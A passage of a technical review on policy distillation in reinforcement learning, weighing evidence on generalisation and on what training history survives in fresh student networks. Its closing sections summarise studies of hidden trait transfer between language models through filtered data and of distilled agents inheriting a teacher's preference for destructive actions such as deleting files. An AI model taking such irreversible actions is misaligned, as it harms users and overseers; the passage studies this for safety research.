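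The shuffled condition is also the least like the problem ITER was meant to solve. Shuffling makes most of the old features useless, and the legacy feature hypothesis predicts little harm from useless features. The damage looks more like a loss of trainability. The growing set of mazes is a better test of legacy features, but the comparison there does not distinguish between the methods.

Combinations of remedies do not carry over reliably between algorithms either. Juliani and Ash got their best results by adding layer normalisation, but in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, SAC agents with resets and layer normalisation did worse than those with resets alone at every level of observation noise tested.

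None of these comparisons includes ITER. Juliani and Ash cite it without testing it, as do Maheshwari and colleagues. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for methods that preserve plasticity, groups them into resets, normalisation, activation functions and optimisers, with no category for distillation. One reason may be the compute ITER needs, since each of Igl and colleagues' ProcGen runs used four GPUs for about a day. We therefore don't know whether ITER is worth that much compute compared with AltNet or gentle shrink and perturb. To bear on path dependence, a test would have to compare the agents' action probabilities as well as their returns.

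## Whether distilled agents perform better in unseen environments

Igl and colleagues compared the returns of agents trained with PPO alone and with PPO plus ITER on Multiroom and Boxoban, two kinds of randomly generated puzzle, and on ProcGen. Later studies distilled agents only once, after training, and measured how well the students performed outside the training environments. These results are evidence about generalisation and don't establish whether the influence of the teacher's history is gone.

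### New layouts in Multiroom and Boxoban

Each episode of Multiroom has a new layout of one to four connected rooms, and the agent starts in the room furthest from the goal. It can turn, move forward, and open or close doors. The standard version shows the agent only its immediate surroundings, which makes different layouts look similar. Igl and colleagues showed it the whole grid instead, so that it had to generalise across layouts.

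Over 12 seeds, agents trained with ITER earned a higher average return than agents trained with PPO alone, and their advantage was larger in layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues suggest that agents learn to solve the longer layouts late in training, when the changing data have done more damage. But the advantage could also grow because each extra room is another chance to fail. If a PPO agent gets through each room with probability 0.90 and an ITER agent with probability 0.95, the gap between their success rates roughly triples from one-room layouts (90% and 95%) to four-room layouts (66% and 81%), even though the benefit per room is the same.

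In Boxoban, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target, 10 for solving the puzzle and −0.1 for every step. To save computation, Igl and colleagues let the agent pull boxes as well as push them. Agents trained with ITER learned much faster than those trained without it, again over 12 seeds.

Neither task has a separate test set, so there is no generalisation gap to measure. Training and evaluation use the same collection of layouts, which is too large for an agent to succeed by memorising it. Igl and colleagues expected the main benefit on these tasks to be faster learning. The results show that replacing the network several times during training can speed up learning, but not how the agents would perform on kinds of layout they had not trained on.

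### Separate test levels in ProcGen

Igl and colleagues ran a stricter test on six ProcGen games: StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber, Ninja, Fruitbot and BigFish. For each game, they trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on others. They added ITER to two methods, PPO and IBAC. IBAC (information bottleneck actor-critic) discourages the network from keeping more information about the image than it needs. All the agents also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

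To average over games with different scoring, they divided each agent's test score by PPO's final test score in the same game. ITER raised the average ratio for both PPO and IBAC. The paper gives the results only as curves, but the effect looks modest, since none of the averages rises much above 1.1.

An average like this can hide large differences between games. If ITER raised the score by 60% in one game and did nothing in the other five, the average would still be 1.1. The curves for single games are therefore more informative. In BigFish, ITER improved performance on both training and test levels, so the agent may have learned to play better without generalising any better. In Climber, test performance rose while training performance did not, so the generalisation gap shrank. The legacy feature hypothesis predicts this second pattern, because it says the damage is in how the network responds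 to new inputs.

The strength of the evidence from Climber depends on the number of runs, which the paper reports inconsistently. The caption for the averages gives five runs per game and 30 in total, while the caption for the individual games gives two random seeds. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference between two methods has to be about 1.5 standard deviations with five runs per method and about 4.3 with two.

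The number of games is inconsistent too. The main text gives the number of environments as five but lists six, and the appendix lists Fruitbot, one of the six, as excluded. Six games with five runs each do make 30, so six is probably right.

Because each run took a lot of compute, Igl and colleagues tested ITER on a subset of the sixteen games, chosen partly for how much room they left for improvement. They used earlier published results to exclude games with a small generalisation gap, such as Chaser and BossFight, and games in which test performance stopped improving soon after training began, such as CaveFlyer and Maze. This was a sensible use of limited compute, but it means the average gain over the chosen games probably overstates what ITER would achieve across all sixteen.

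The ablations mentioned earlier also come from these games. Sequential training did about as well as parallel training, and students trained without the reward terms did worse.

### One distillation after training

Lyle and colleagues tried a much simpler procedure. They took PPO agents that had trained on only ten levels of each ProcGen game and trained a fresh network to copy each agent's policy on states the agent had visited. The student had no value function to fit, and it was not trained on reward during distillation or afterwards.

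Their loss reversed the direction of ITER's KL divergence, weighting each action by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. If a teacher in the maze goes up with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01, and its student goes up or right with equal probability, the divergence is 1.61 by this measure and 0.64 by ITER's. The reversed version more heavily penalizes a student that often takes actions its teacher avoids.

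Test performance improved clearly in five of the sixteen games: BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. Lyle and colleagues also report that the students' generalisation gap was consistently no larger than the teachers'. Their plot compares the students' test scores with the teachers' training and test scores, so it doesn't show whether the students still played the training levels as well as their teachers did.

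BigFish and Climber stand out in both studies, even though the procedures differed and one study used 500 training levels while the other used ten. Igl and colleagues had excluded CaveFlyer, Chaser and BossFight, where the other study found gains. An agent trained on ten levels can overfit far more than one trained on 500, so the same game may have left little room for distillation to improve the agent in one study and much more in the other.

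Lyle and colleagues also distilled value-based agents in four Atari games. One kind of student learned to reproduce its teacher's value estimates for every action in each state. Another, trained by behaviour cloning, learned only to predict the teacher's action, with a small bonus for keeping its policy random. The researchers then added random noise to the game images and checked whether each network still chose the same action. They also blended pairs of images and checked whether the network's action for the blend matched its action for either original.

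Both kinds of student were more consistent than their teachers in these tests, and the behaviour-cloning students were the most robust to noise. Consistency alone proves little, since a network that always chooses the same action is perfectly consistent, but the behaviour-cloning students also matched or nearly matched their teachers' scores in three of the four games. The value students had a smaller advantage, but it is easier to interpret because they produce the same kind of output as their teachers. A network that predicts actions may be more robust partly because its outputs separate the actions more sharply, whereas the values of different actions are often so close that a little noise can change which is highest.

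Testing an agent on noisy or blended images doesn't measure how well it handles new levels, because an agent unaffected by noise could still play badly in a level with a new layout.

### A bound for ensembles of students

The PPO agents in these studies may have suffered from their training history, but a fresh student could do better for other reasons. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues, analyses a case in which the teacher's history plays no part. The student is an ensemble of $N$ networks with different initial weights, which all copy the same teacher and whose outputs are averaged.

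The theory relies on symmetry. For example, suppose a robot arm with two joints has to move its hand to a goal. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, and the best torques for the joints are the same wherever it is. If the students see the arm at only four shoulder positions, 90° apart, they have to work out from those that rotating the whole scene doesn't change the best torques.

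Let $G$ be the set of all rotations that can occur in testing and $B$ the smaller set of training rotations. The distance between them is

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert$$

where $\psi$ turns a rotation into the matrix that carries it out. For each test rotation, one finds the nearest training rotation, and $\kappa$ is the distance in the worst case. Two rotations that differ by an angle $\delta$ are $2\sin(\delta/2)$ apart. With four training positions, the worst test position is 45° from the nearest of them, so $\kappa = 2\sin(22.5°) \approx 0.77$.

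If the teacher is optimal in the training environments, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^* - J_{\text{student}} \le \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1 - \gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\big)}\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible return in the test environments and $J_{\text{student}}$ is the ensemble's return. $L_R$ and $L_T$ limit how sharply the reward and the next state can change in response to small changes in the current state or action, and $L_\pi$ does the same for the student's choice of action. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network and the data, and $C_2$ also depends on how the initial weights are drawn.

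The proof begins with an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks. A single network responds unequally to different directions because its initial weights are random, but these differences cancel in an infinite average. If the training data also represent the four rotations equally, the average output is the same for all four versions of any state, including states outside the training data. For a rotation in between, the average output can differ from that at the nearest training rotation by an amount proportional to $\kappa$. A finite ensemble adds random error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The last step converts errors in the actions into lost return, which produces the fraction in front.

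Within the large brackets, adding students reduces the random error but cannot reduce $\kappa$, because students that have all seen too few rotations tend to make the same mistakes. Using more varied data does reduce $\kappa$.

The bound holds only if $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi) < 1$, which is a severe restriction. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an environment in which two nearby states can stay equally far apart after the same action ($L_T = 1$), $L_\pi$ would have to be below about 0.01, so the student's action could hardly depend on the state. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound does not guarantee better performance, and they treat the theorem as a source of ideas to test.

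The theorem also compares the student only with the best possible policy, not with its teacher. Under the theorem, the teacher could be arbitrarily bad outside the training environments, but it could also be perfect there, in which case distillation could only make performance worse.

### Tests with a robot arm

Weltevrede and colleagues first tested their two recommendations on the robot arm. The training return was between 1.16 and 1.17 in every condition, so the students differed only in how well they performed with new shoulder positions. Each test return below is an average over 20 seeds, with $\kappa$ calculated as above.

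| Training rotations | Students in the ensemble | $\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Both recommendations improved performance, but adding data helped more than adding students. Increasing the training rotations from four to eight raised a single student's return by 0.33, while increasing the number of students from one to a hundred raised the return by 0.20.

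The teacher in this experiment was a fixed sequence of torques that Weltevrede and colleagues wrote by hand, so it had no training history for a fresh network to undo. Because it ignored the shoulder's position, it would have worked equally well at every position, so all the students were worse than their teacher in the test positions. The experiment shows how to make one student generalise better than another, but provides no evidence that a student can generalise better than its teacher.

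In a harder version, the arm also started in different poses. The teacher was now a SAC agent trained on the full range of positions and poses, so it was again close to optimal in testing. A student that learned from four starting situations had a test return of 0.39. Adding twelve more, made by combining the four poses with the other shoulder positions, raised this to 0.48. Adding twelve random poses instead did just as well, at 0.49, so the data did not need to respect the symmetry in the theorem. The extra situations also meant more data, and this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

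### Ten students in Four Rooms

In their Four Rooms experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and trained the teacher by reinforcement learning on the training environments alone. The agent has to reach a goal in a gridworld of four rooms connected by doorways. Configurations differ in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent, and in the direction the agent faces. The experiment used 200 configurations for training, another 40 for tuning and another 200 for the final test.

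The teachers were PPO agents trained for 8 million steps with a method called Explore-Go. At the start of each episode, a separate policy that ignores reward explores for a while, and the PPO agent takes over from wherever it ends up, so the agent trains from more varied starting points. The teachers' average return was 0.92 in the training configurations and 0.74 in the test configurations.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared three sets of 500,000 states for distillation. The first came from the teacher's ordinary play in the training configurations. The second came from the teacher's play after a random period of exploration at the start of each episode. In the third, half the states came from ordinary play and half were visited by the exploring policy. They repeated the comparison with 20 teachers.

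Ensembles of ten students matched their teachers' training return of 0.92 with all three datasets. On the test configurations, students trained on either of the two more varied datasets did significantly better than students trained on ordinary play, and ensembles of ten did better than single students with every dataset. An ensemble of ten trained on play after exploration did significantly better than the original PPO agent.

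Collecting the data for that ensemble took only about 12% more steps in the environment, but computing time rose by a larger proportion. Training a teacher took about two hours and each distillation about ten minutes, so ten students added more than an hour and a half. The ensemble also has to run ten networks every time it acts.

The experiment also shows why it helps to copy a teacher's probabilities instead of its recorded actions. In the mixed dataset, half the recorded actions came from a policy that did not pursue the goal. Behaviour-cloning students copied those actions and did considerably worse. Distilled students trained on the same states but learned the PPO teacher's action probabilities there, so they benefited from the variety of states without copying the bad actions. Even when all the data comes from the teacher, each recorded action is only one random sample from its policy.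 Behaviour cloning overfitted so quickly that its best results on held-out data came after one or two passes through the training data, compared with 50 to 100 for distillation.

### Separating the explanations

The gains could come from fixed learning targets, the absence of temporal-difference updates, a regularising effect of imitation itself, averaging over initial weights, or more varied data. Most of the experiments change several of these at once.

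| Experiment | Fixed teacher | No temporal-difference updates in the student | Several students averaged | More varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, parallel | No | No | No | No |
| ITER, sequential | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lyle and colleagues, ProcGen | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Four Rooms, one student, ordinary play | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Four Rooms, ten students, play after exploration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

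Averaging is the easiest explanation to assess. It cannot explain the results of ITER or the method of Lyle and colleagues, which each use one student at a time. But it clearly contributed in Four Rooms, where ten students beat one on the same data. The averaged networks may not need to be students, since averaging ten separately trained PPO agents might work as well, though it would take ten times as much training.

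More varied data cannot easily explain the gains on ProcGen either, since those students learned from their teachers' own experience. Varied data did make a clear difference in Four Rooms, where every dataset was the same size. The best ensemble there combined fresh weights with averaging and varied data, so its advantage over the teacher does not isolate the effect of fresh weights. Comparing the teacher with a single student trained on ordinary play comes closer, but the teacher had trained from more varied starting points than that student saw.

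Igl and colleagues attribute ITER's success mainly to more stable training. Their best evidence is that fresh networks, trained only to copy the answers of image classifiers that had a bad start to training, recovered the test accuracy those classifiers had lost. The experiment involved no temporal-difference learning, averaging, or new images. The fresh networks also saw only the predicted class for each image, so they could not have benefited from the finer information in the original classifiers' probabilities.

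But the damaged networks classified about 99.8% of the training images correctly, so copying their answers was almost the same as training on the true labels, and we would expect a fresh network to do well with those. The experiment shows that a fresh start on fixed data is enough to repair this kind of damage. A reinforcement-learning agent has no true labels, so its student depends on how good the teacher's policy is.

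The closest test of fixed targets within reinforcement learning is the comparison between sequential and parallel ITER. The parallel student copies a teacher that is still changing, yet it did about as well as the sequential student. This is weak evidence that the teacher doesn't need to be perfectly fixed, but it does not refute the general explanation, because even the parallel student's teacher changes fairly little.

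Lyle and colleagues attribute the benefit of distillation to both fixed targets and the absence of temporal-difference updates, but their experiments introduce both at once, so they can't separate the two effects. ITER's results suggest that distillation can help even with temporal-difference updates. ITER trains its students with these updates both during and after distillation, and the students still generalise better than ordinary PPO agents, though their teachers' values may protect them from the worst early targets.

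The ITER students without reward terms made no temporal-difference updates during distillation and did worse, but this does not settle whether avoiding those updates helps. Removing the reward terms also stopped the students from learning which actions earned reward. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, learning from reward raised students' scores even on the levels they trained on, so losing it could easily outweigh any benefit from avoiding temporal-difference updates.

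In BigFish, Heist and Miner, keeping the value function out of the policy network lowered the policy's update rank early in training. If distillation helped mainly in this way, students should have improved in all three games, but only BigFish is among the five clear successes. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because other obstacles could have kept scores low in Heist and Miner.

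A cleaner experiment would train two fresh students on the same states by imitation alone, with no temporal-difference updates. One would copy the finished teacher throughout. The other would copy saved versions of the teacher in order, from the earliest to the last, so only its targets would change during training. If this second student generalised worse even after a long period of copying the finished teacher, changing targets alone would be enough to harm generalisation.

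### Imitation as a form of regularisation

Distillation can improve even networks trained on fixed data, which do not have the kind of damage ITER is meant to repair. Igl and colleagues cite the example of *Born Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), which raised test accuracy by distilling classifiers into students with the same architecture.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) gave a mathematical account of such gains in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. A simple version of the idea uses linear regression with a penalty of strength $c$ on large weights. The training targets can be divided into separate patterns, each with a strength $d$ that measures how easily the model can represent it. The penalised fit keeps a fraction $d/(d+c)$ of each pattern. A student with the same penalty, fitted to its teacher's outputs, keeps the same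 fraction of what the teacher kept. After $k$ fits in a row, counting the original one, the fraction left is

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^k$$

With $c = 1$, a strong pattern with $d = 9$ shrinks to 0.90 after one fit, 0.81 after two and 0.59 after five. A weak pattern with $d = 1$ shrinks to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.03. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, one or two rounds of distillation help the model generalise. Many more rounds would wear away the strong patterns too. Without the penalty, the fraction is always 1 and distillation changes nothing.

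The ProcGen agents did have such a penalty, so this effect could have contributed to ITER's gains. Igl and colleagues argue that ordinary regularisation is not enough to prevent the damage caused by changing data, because ITER improved agents that already had weight decay and IBAC. But agents with two forms of regularisation could still benefit from a third. The improvement could therefore come from repairing the representation or from extra regularisation through imitation.

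Studies in which agents imitate each other make the regularisation account more plausible. In *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation* (2020), several agents trained in different randomised versions of an environment while learning to match each other's policies. All of them became more robust in new environments without being distilled into a central student. *Representation Convergence* also found that mutual distillation made policies more robust to irrelevant features of the image, and proved that increasing this robustness improves generalisation. These agents kept their own networks, so a fresh start cannot account for the benefit. Unlike an ITER student, however, each agent could learn from partners with a different history, and in the peer-to-peer study the partners had also trained in different environments.

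Distilling a student again, with no reinforcement learning in between, would help to distinguish regularisation from repair. The first student imitates a fixed teacher, so it should have little damage from changing targets for a second distillation to repair. If repair is the main benefit, nearly all the improvement in unseen environments should come from the first distillation. If imitation acts as a regulariser, the second could improve performance further, or harm it by regularising too strongly. ITER's repeated rounds cannot separate the two explanations, because each student returns to reinforcement learning before it becomes a teacher.

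## Which effects of training history survive distillation

No published study seems to have compared agents with different training histories before and after distilling them into fresh networks. The evidence comes instead from image classifiers and language models, and from an argument about what a fresh student can learn from its teacher.

Two things determine the student's final weights: the distillation data, and the student's own random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its batches. The data include the states, the teacher's outputs in those states and, in ITER, the recorded actions and rewards. If the student's random choices are independent of the teacher, the teacher's history $H$ can affect the student's weights $\theta_S$ only through the data $D$. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality,

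$$I(H;\theta_S) \le I(H;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Two teachers that give the same outputs in the same states are therefore interchangeable, however much they differ inside. A legacy feature that affects none of those outputs cannot reach the student.

This is only an upper limit, and the data can contain a lot of information about the teacher's history, including which states it used to visit, which of several equally good actions it came to prefer, and how strongly. The argument fails if the student inherits any of the teacher's weights, because the student's initial weights then depend on $H$ too.

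### Actions on training states

A student distilled from the maze agent that goes up learns the same route. The more closely the student copies its teacher, the more it retains the effects of chance events early in the teacher's training.

Learning from reward is unlikely to change the student's inherited choice of route. Suppose the student sometimes goes right instead and enters the bottom corridor, where its teacher had little experience to pass on. If it wanders and takes 12 moves to reach the goal, its return from the start is $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$, compared with 0.48 by the upper route. Until it learns to get through the corridor efficiently, it earns a higher return from the route it inherited.

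Students often don't copy their teachers exactly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, which could have matched their teachers perfectly. When a small network was trained on handwritten digits with enough extra images, students agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. Agreement was far lower with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Adding artificial images to the distillation data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been outperforming its teacher partly by failing to match it. Stanton and colleagues identified optimisation as a key reason for the mismatch, since students did not fully match their teachers even on the training data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found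 that agreement between teachers and students with the same architecture was always below 100%.

Imperfect copying removes the influence of history only if the errors make students with different histories more alike. If a student of the agent that goes up and a student of the agent that goes right both end up closer to choosing each direction 50% of the time, the gap between them shrinks. The average gap stays the same if each student instead strays from its teacher in a random direction, though the agents become noisier.

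The percentage of states in which student and teacher agree cannot distinguish these cases, because competent models agree on many inputs anyway. Among three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, for example, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of images, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled a second student from an independent teacher and checked how often that student agreed with the first teacher.

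The same control would work for agents. Suppose the student of the agent that goes up chooses that agent's preferred action in 97% of states, and a student of another agent chooses the same action in 83%. Only the 14-point difference is evidence that the first student learned something specific to its teacher.

### Actions in unseen states

A student trained only on states its teacher visited has no data on how to act in other states, so its behaviour there depends on how its network generalises.

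Distillation can completely erase some effects of training history. The two agents described earlier both use the upper route but would act differently in the bottom corridor. If they produce the same distillation data, their students will on average behave the same way in the corridor, because the data doesn't show how the teachers differ there.

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained on two goals in a row offer a more realistic case. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, kept its preference for blue and for diamonds. In the simplified version of their model, a fresh student that learns only from mazes containing a red cross has to reproduce a total value of 1 for the red cross. It can do this by giving 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross, without giving any value to blue or diamonds. The model therefore predicts that distillation would remove the old preference,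 provided that the teacher's outputs in the red-cross mazes contain no other trace of it. If the distillation data included mazes with both objects, the student would learn the preference directly from the teacher's choices. Nobody has run this experiment, though it would need only the agents and tests that Brown and Young already had.

How closely a student copies its teacher in unfamiliar states depends on which of them acts during distillation. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compared training on states the teacher reached with training on states the student reached, using the teacher's action probabilities as targets in both cases. When the student acted, it matched the teacher much better outside the states that agents typically visit, and it needed on average about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's full performance. Letting the student act therefore helps produce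 a faithful copy, but it also risks preserving the effects of the teacher's training history. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs in states the teacher rarely visited, where those outputs may be little more than accidents of training.

A student's random seed adds new variation in unseen states. In the robot-arm experiment in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, single students that learned from four shoulder positions had almost identical returns in those positions, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over 20 seeds. In new positions, the standard deviation was 0.111. All the students copied the same fixed sequence of torques, so differences between teachers cannot explain the spread. Averaging the outputs of several students did not reliably reduce the spread. The standard deviation was 0.084 for ensembles of ten and 0.132 for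 ensembles of a hundred.

In states absent from the distillation data, a student's behaviour may no longer depend on its teacher's early training, but it does depend on the student's own initial weights, which are also part of training history. Researchers who distil only one student from each teacher could easily mistake the resulting variation between students for an effect inherited from the teachers.

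### The rebuilt representation

A fresh student has to build its representation from scratch, using targets shaped by its teacher's history. In the closest thing to a direct test of the result, Igl and colleagues distilled the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, which had a bad start. After 1,000 epochs of training only on the teacher's predicted classes, the students recovered the lost test accuracy, whichever kind of damage the teacher had.

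The data-processing argument explains why this worked so well. The damaged and undisturbed classifiers gave almost the same labels to the training images, but they differed greatly on images that no student was trained on.

The experiment is good evidence that a fresh network does not inherit damage that doesn't show in its teacher's outputs on the training data. It provides little evidence about differences that do show there, such as a preferred route. It also used supervised learning and a single round of distillation, and Igl and colleagues measured only the students' accuracy. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 15% of test images can disagree on as many as 30% of them, so students of differently damaged teachers might be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

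A later experiment with language models separates the role of the old weights from that of the outputs. Unlearning is the attempt to remove a particular capability from a trained model. The usual methods suppress the capability in the model's outputs, but a little further training often restores it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether the capability would return even after perfect suppression.

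Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another of the same design on the English half alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students, one starting with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs on English and Korean text almost perfectly. The researchers then trained each student on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started with the bilingual model's weights quickly regained its ability in Korean, while the one that started with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers found the same pattern with models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

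The two students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, and their training differed only in whether it started from the old weights or from new random ones. Starting from random weights removed an effect of training history that the old weights preserved, which no longer showed in the outputs and appeared only when the model had to learn again. This is the clearest evidence so far that replacing the network can erase an effect of history on later learning, and that training the old network to give the right outputs is not enough to do so.

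An oracle is rarely available, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the trained models and distilled the results into fresh networks. The students relearned the suppressed skills much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from a method that had worked poorly on arithmetic even before distillation. Its teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method's teacher. A student can learn any part of a skill that still shows in its teacher's outputs.

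A further experiment tested students that kept part of the old weights. It applied a form of shrink and perturb to the suppressed model, then used distillation to repair the damage. Resistance to relearning rose with the share of each old weight removed, roughly in a straight line for Korean. For arithmetic, the improvement was meaningful only once that share reached 55%. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The effects of training history therefore seem to weaken gradually as more of each old weight is removed, and a remedy that keeps most of each weight may leave much of their influence in place.

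In these experiments, unlike in ITER, the teacher either had never learned the unwanted skill or had been trained to suppress it before distillation began. ITER has no step that looks for unwanted effects of history and removes them from the teacher's behaviour. It can remove effects that no longer influence the teacher's outputs, but the student will learn any habit that still affects how the teacher acts in the distillation states.

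### Hidden transfer and shared initial weights

A teacher's outputs can also carry traces of its history that nobody reading them would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy came to favour owls as well.

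They also proved a theorem about why this happens, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, restate: if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The reasoning is short for a squared-error loss. Suppose both networks start at the same weights and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A step of size $\eta$ that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

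$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the two networks start from different weights, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A toy network shows how a student's starting point can affect what it learns from distillation. The network has one adjustable weight, $w$, and two outputs, $3w$ and $2w$. Training on the first output moves the teacher from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.2$, so its outputs become 3.6 and 2.4. A student that also starts at $w = 1$ and learns only to match the second output will end at $w = 1.2$ too, so it gives 3.6 for the first output, which it never saw. If the student's outputs are instead $3w$ and $-2w$, as they might be if its last layer had different random weights, it needs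 $w = -1.2$ to match 2.4, and its first output becomes −3.6, the opposite of the teacher's.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied the effect in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs that had no task. The teacher trained only on the digit outputs. The student then trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. When the student and teacher started from the same weights, the student classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, although its digit outputs had received no training.

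Chauhan and Shah then moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 steps, and the student's accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew. In a separate test, giving the student a completely new last layer reduced its accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. The student could also fail when it shared the teacher's starting weights. A teacher trained with a much higher learning rate still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its weights had moved so far that the student scored only 10.4%.

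These results give a second reason, besides removing old features, to start each student in repeated distillation from new random weights. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights might inherit behaviors unrelated to the states it trains on. However, the network was tiny, and the student learned from noise through outputs that served no purpose. A distilled policy learns from meaningful states through the same outputs it later uses to act, so it can inherit behaviors in more ordinary ways.

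#### Transfer between different language models

Researchers disagree about whether hidden transfer between language models needs shared initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's bias into a slight shift in its outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no convincing transfer when models from the OLMo and Qwen families trained on numbers generated by the other family. After a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs, it named dogs as its favourite 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%.

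Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer occurs without shared initial weights but is usually much weaker than with them. They used small Pythia language models and varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. For each animal preference, they trained many students, under many training settings, on numbers generated by a teacher with that preference, and compared them with control students whose teachers lacked it.

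| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Gains are percentage-point increases in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal. A few pairs that differed in both respects gained far more than the median, up to 61.1 points. Different initial weights therefore make hidden transfer less likely and generally smaller, but do not rule it out.

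When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for the next word, which is closer to what ITER does, they acquired the preference in every condition. Students that shared a model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer came through animal words. The training text contained no animals, but the teacher still gave animal words slightly raised probabilities, and the students learned those too. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained between a smaller teacher and a larger student.

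A policy network's action probabilities could carry history just as openly. A short recording of play will rarely reveal that a teacher takes an old, now pointless action with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, but a student that copies the teacher's probabilities is trained on that difference in every state. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended subliminal learning from preferences to learned skills. In one of its tasks, the effect was significant only when students were given the teacher's probabilities, and even then they performed worse than their teachers. Training on sampled actions would pass on less of this detail, but would also bring the poorer generalisation seen with behaviour cloning.

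None of these students was a fresh network. Even the models with different initial weights had been trained on large amounts of similar text, and may have learned similar links between numbers and animals. Tang and colleagues found that students taken from only 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost none of the preference, though students from later in pretraining learned it easily from the same teachers. This suggests that a student needs some competence before it can pick up such signals. A distilled policy gains competence as it copies, so a fresh start may protect it only early in distillation.

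#### Unsafe habits in distilled agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested agents built on language models. They trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting files or accounts, and recorded its plans for harmless tasks. After discarding every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, they trained students on the rest. They then gave the students tasks in which both destructive and reversible actions were reasonable.

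A student built on the same model as its teacher chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rates in the three training runs were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The average also rose when teacher and student differed in size or came from different model families. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, it rose from 16.2% to 25.5%.

These smaller increases are hard to interpret because a control student, whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, also became more destructive, going from 1.2% to 16.4%. Apparently it learned from the short plans to commit to an action without investigating first. This 15.2-point rise is larger than that of any pair of different models in this test.

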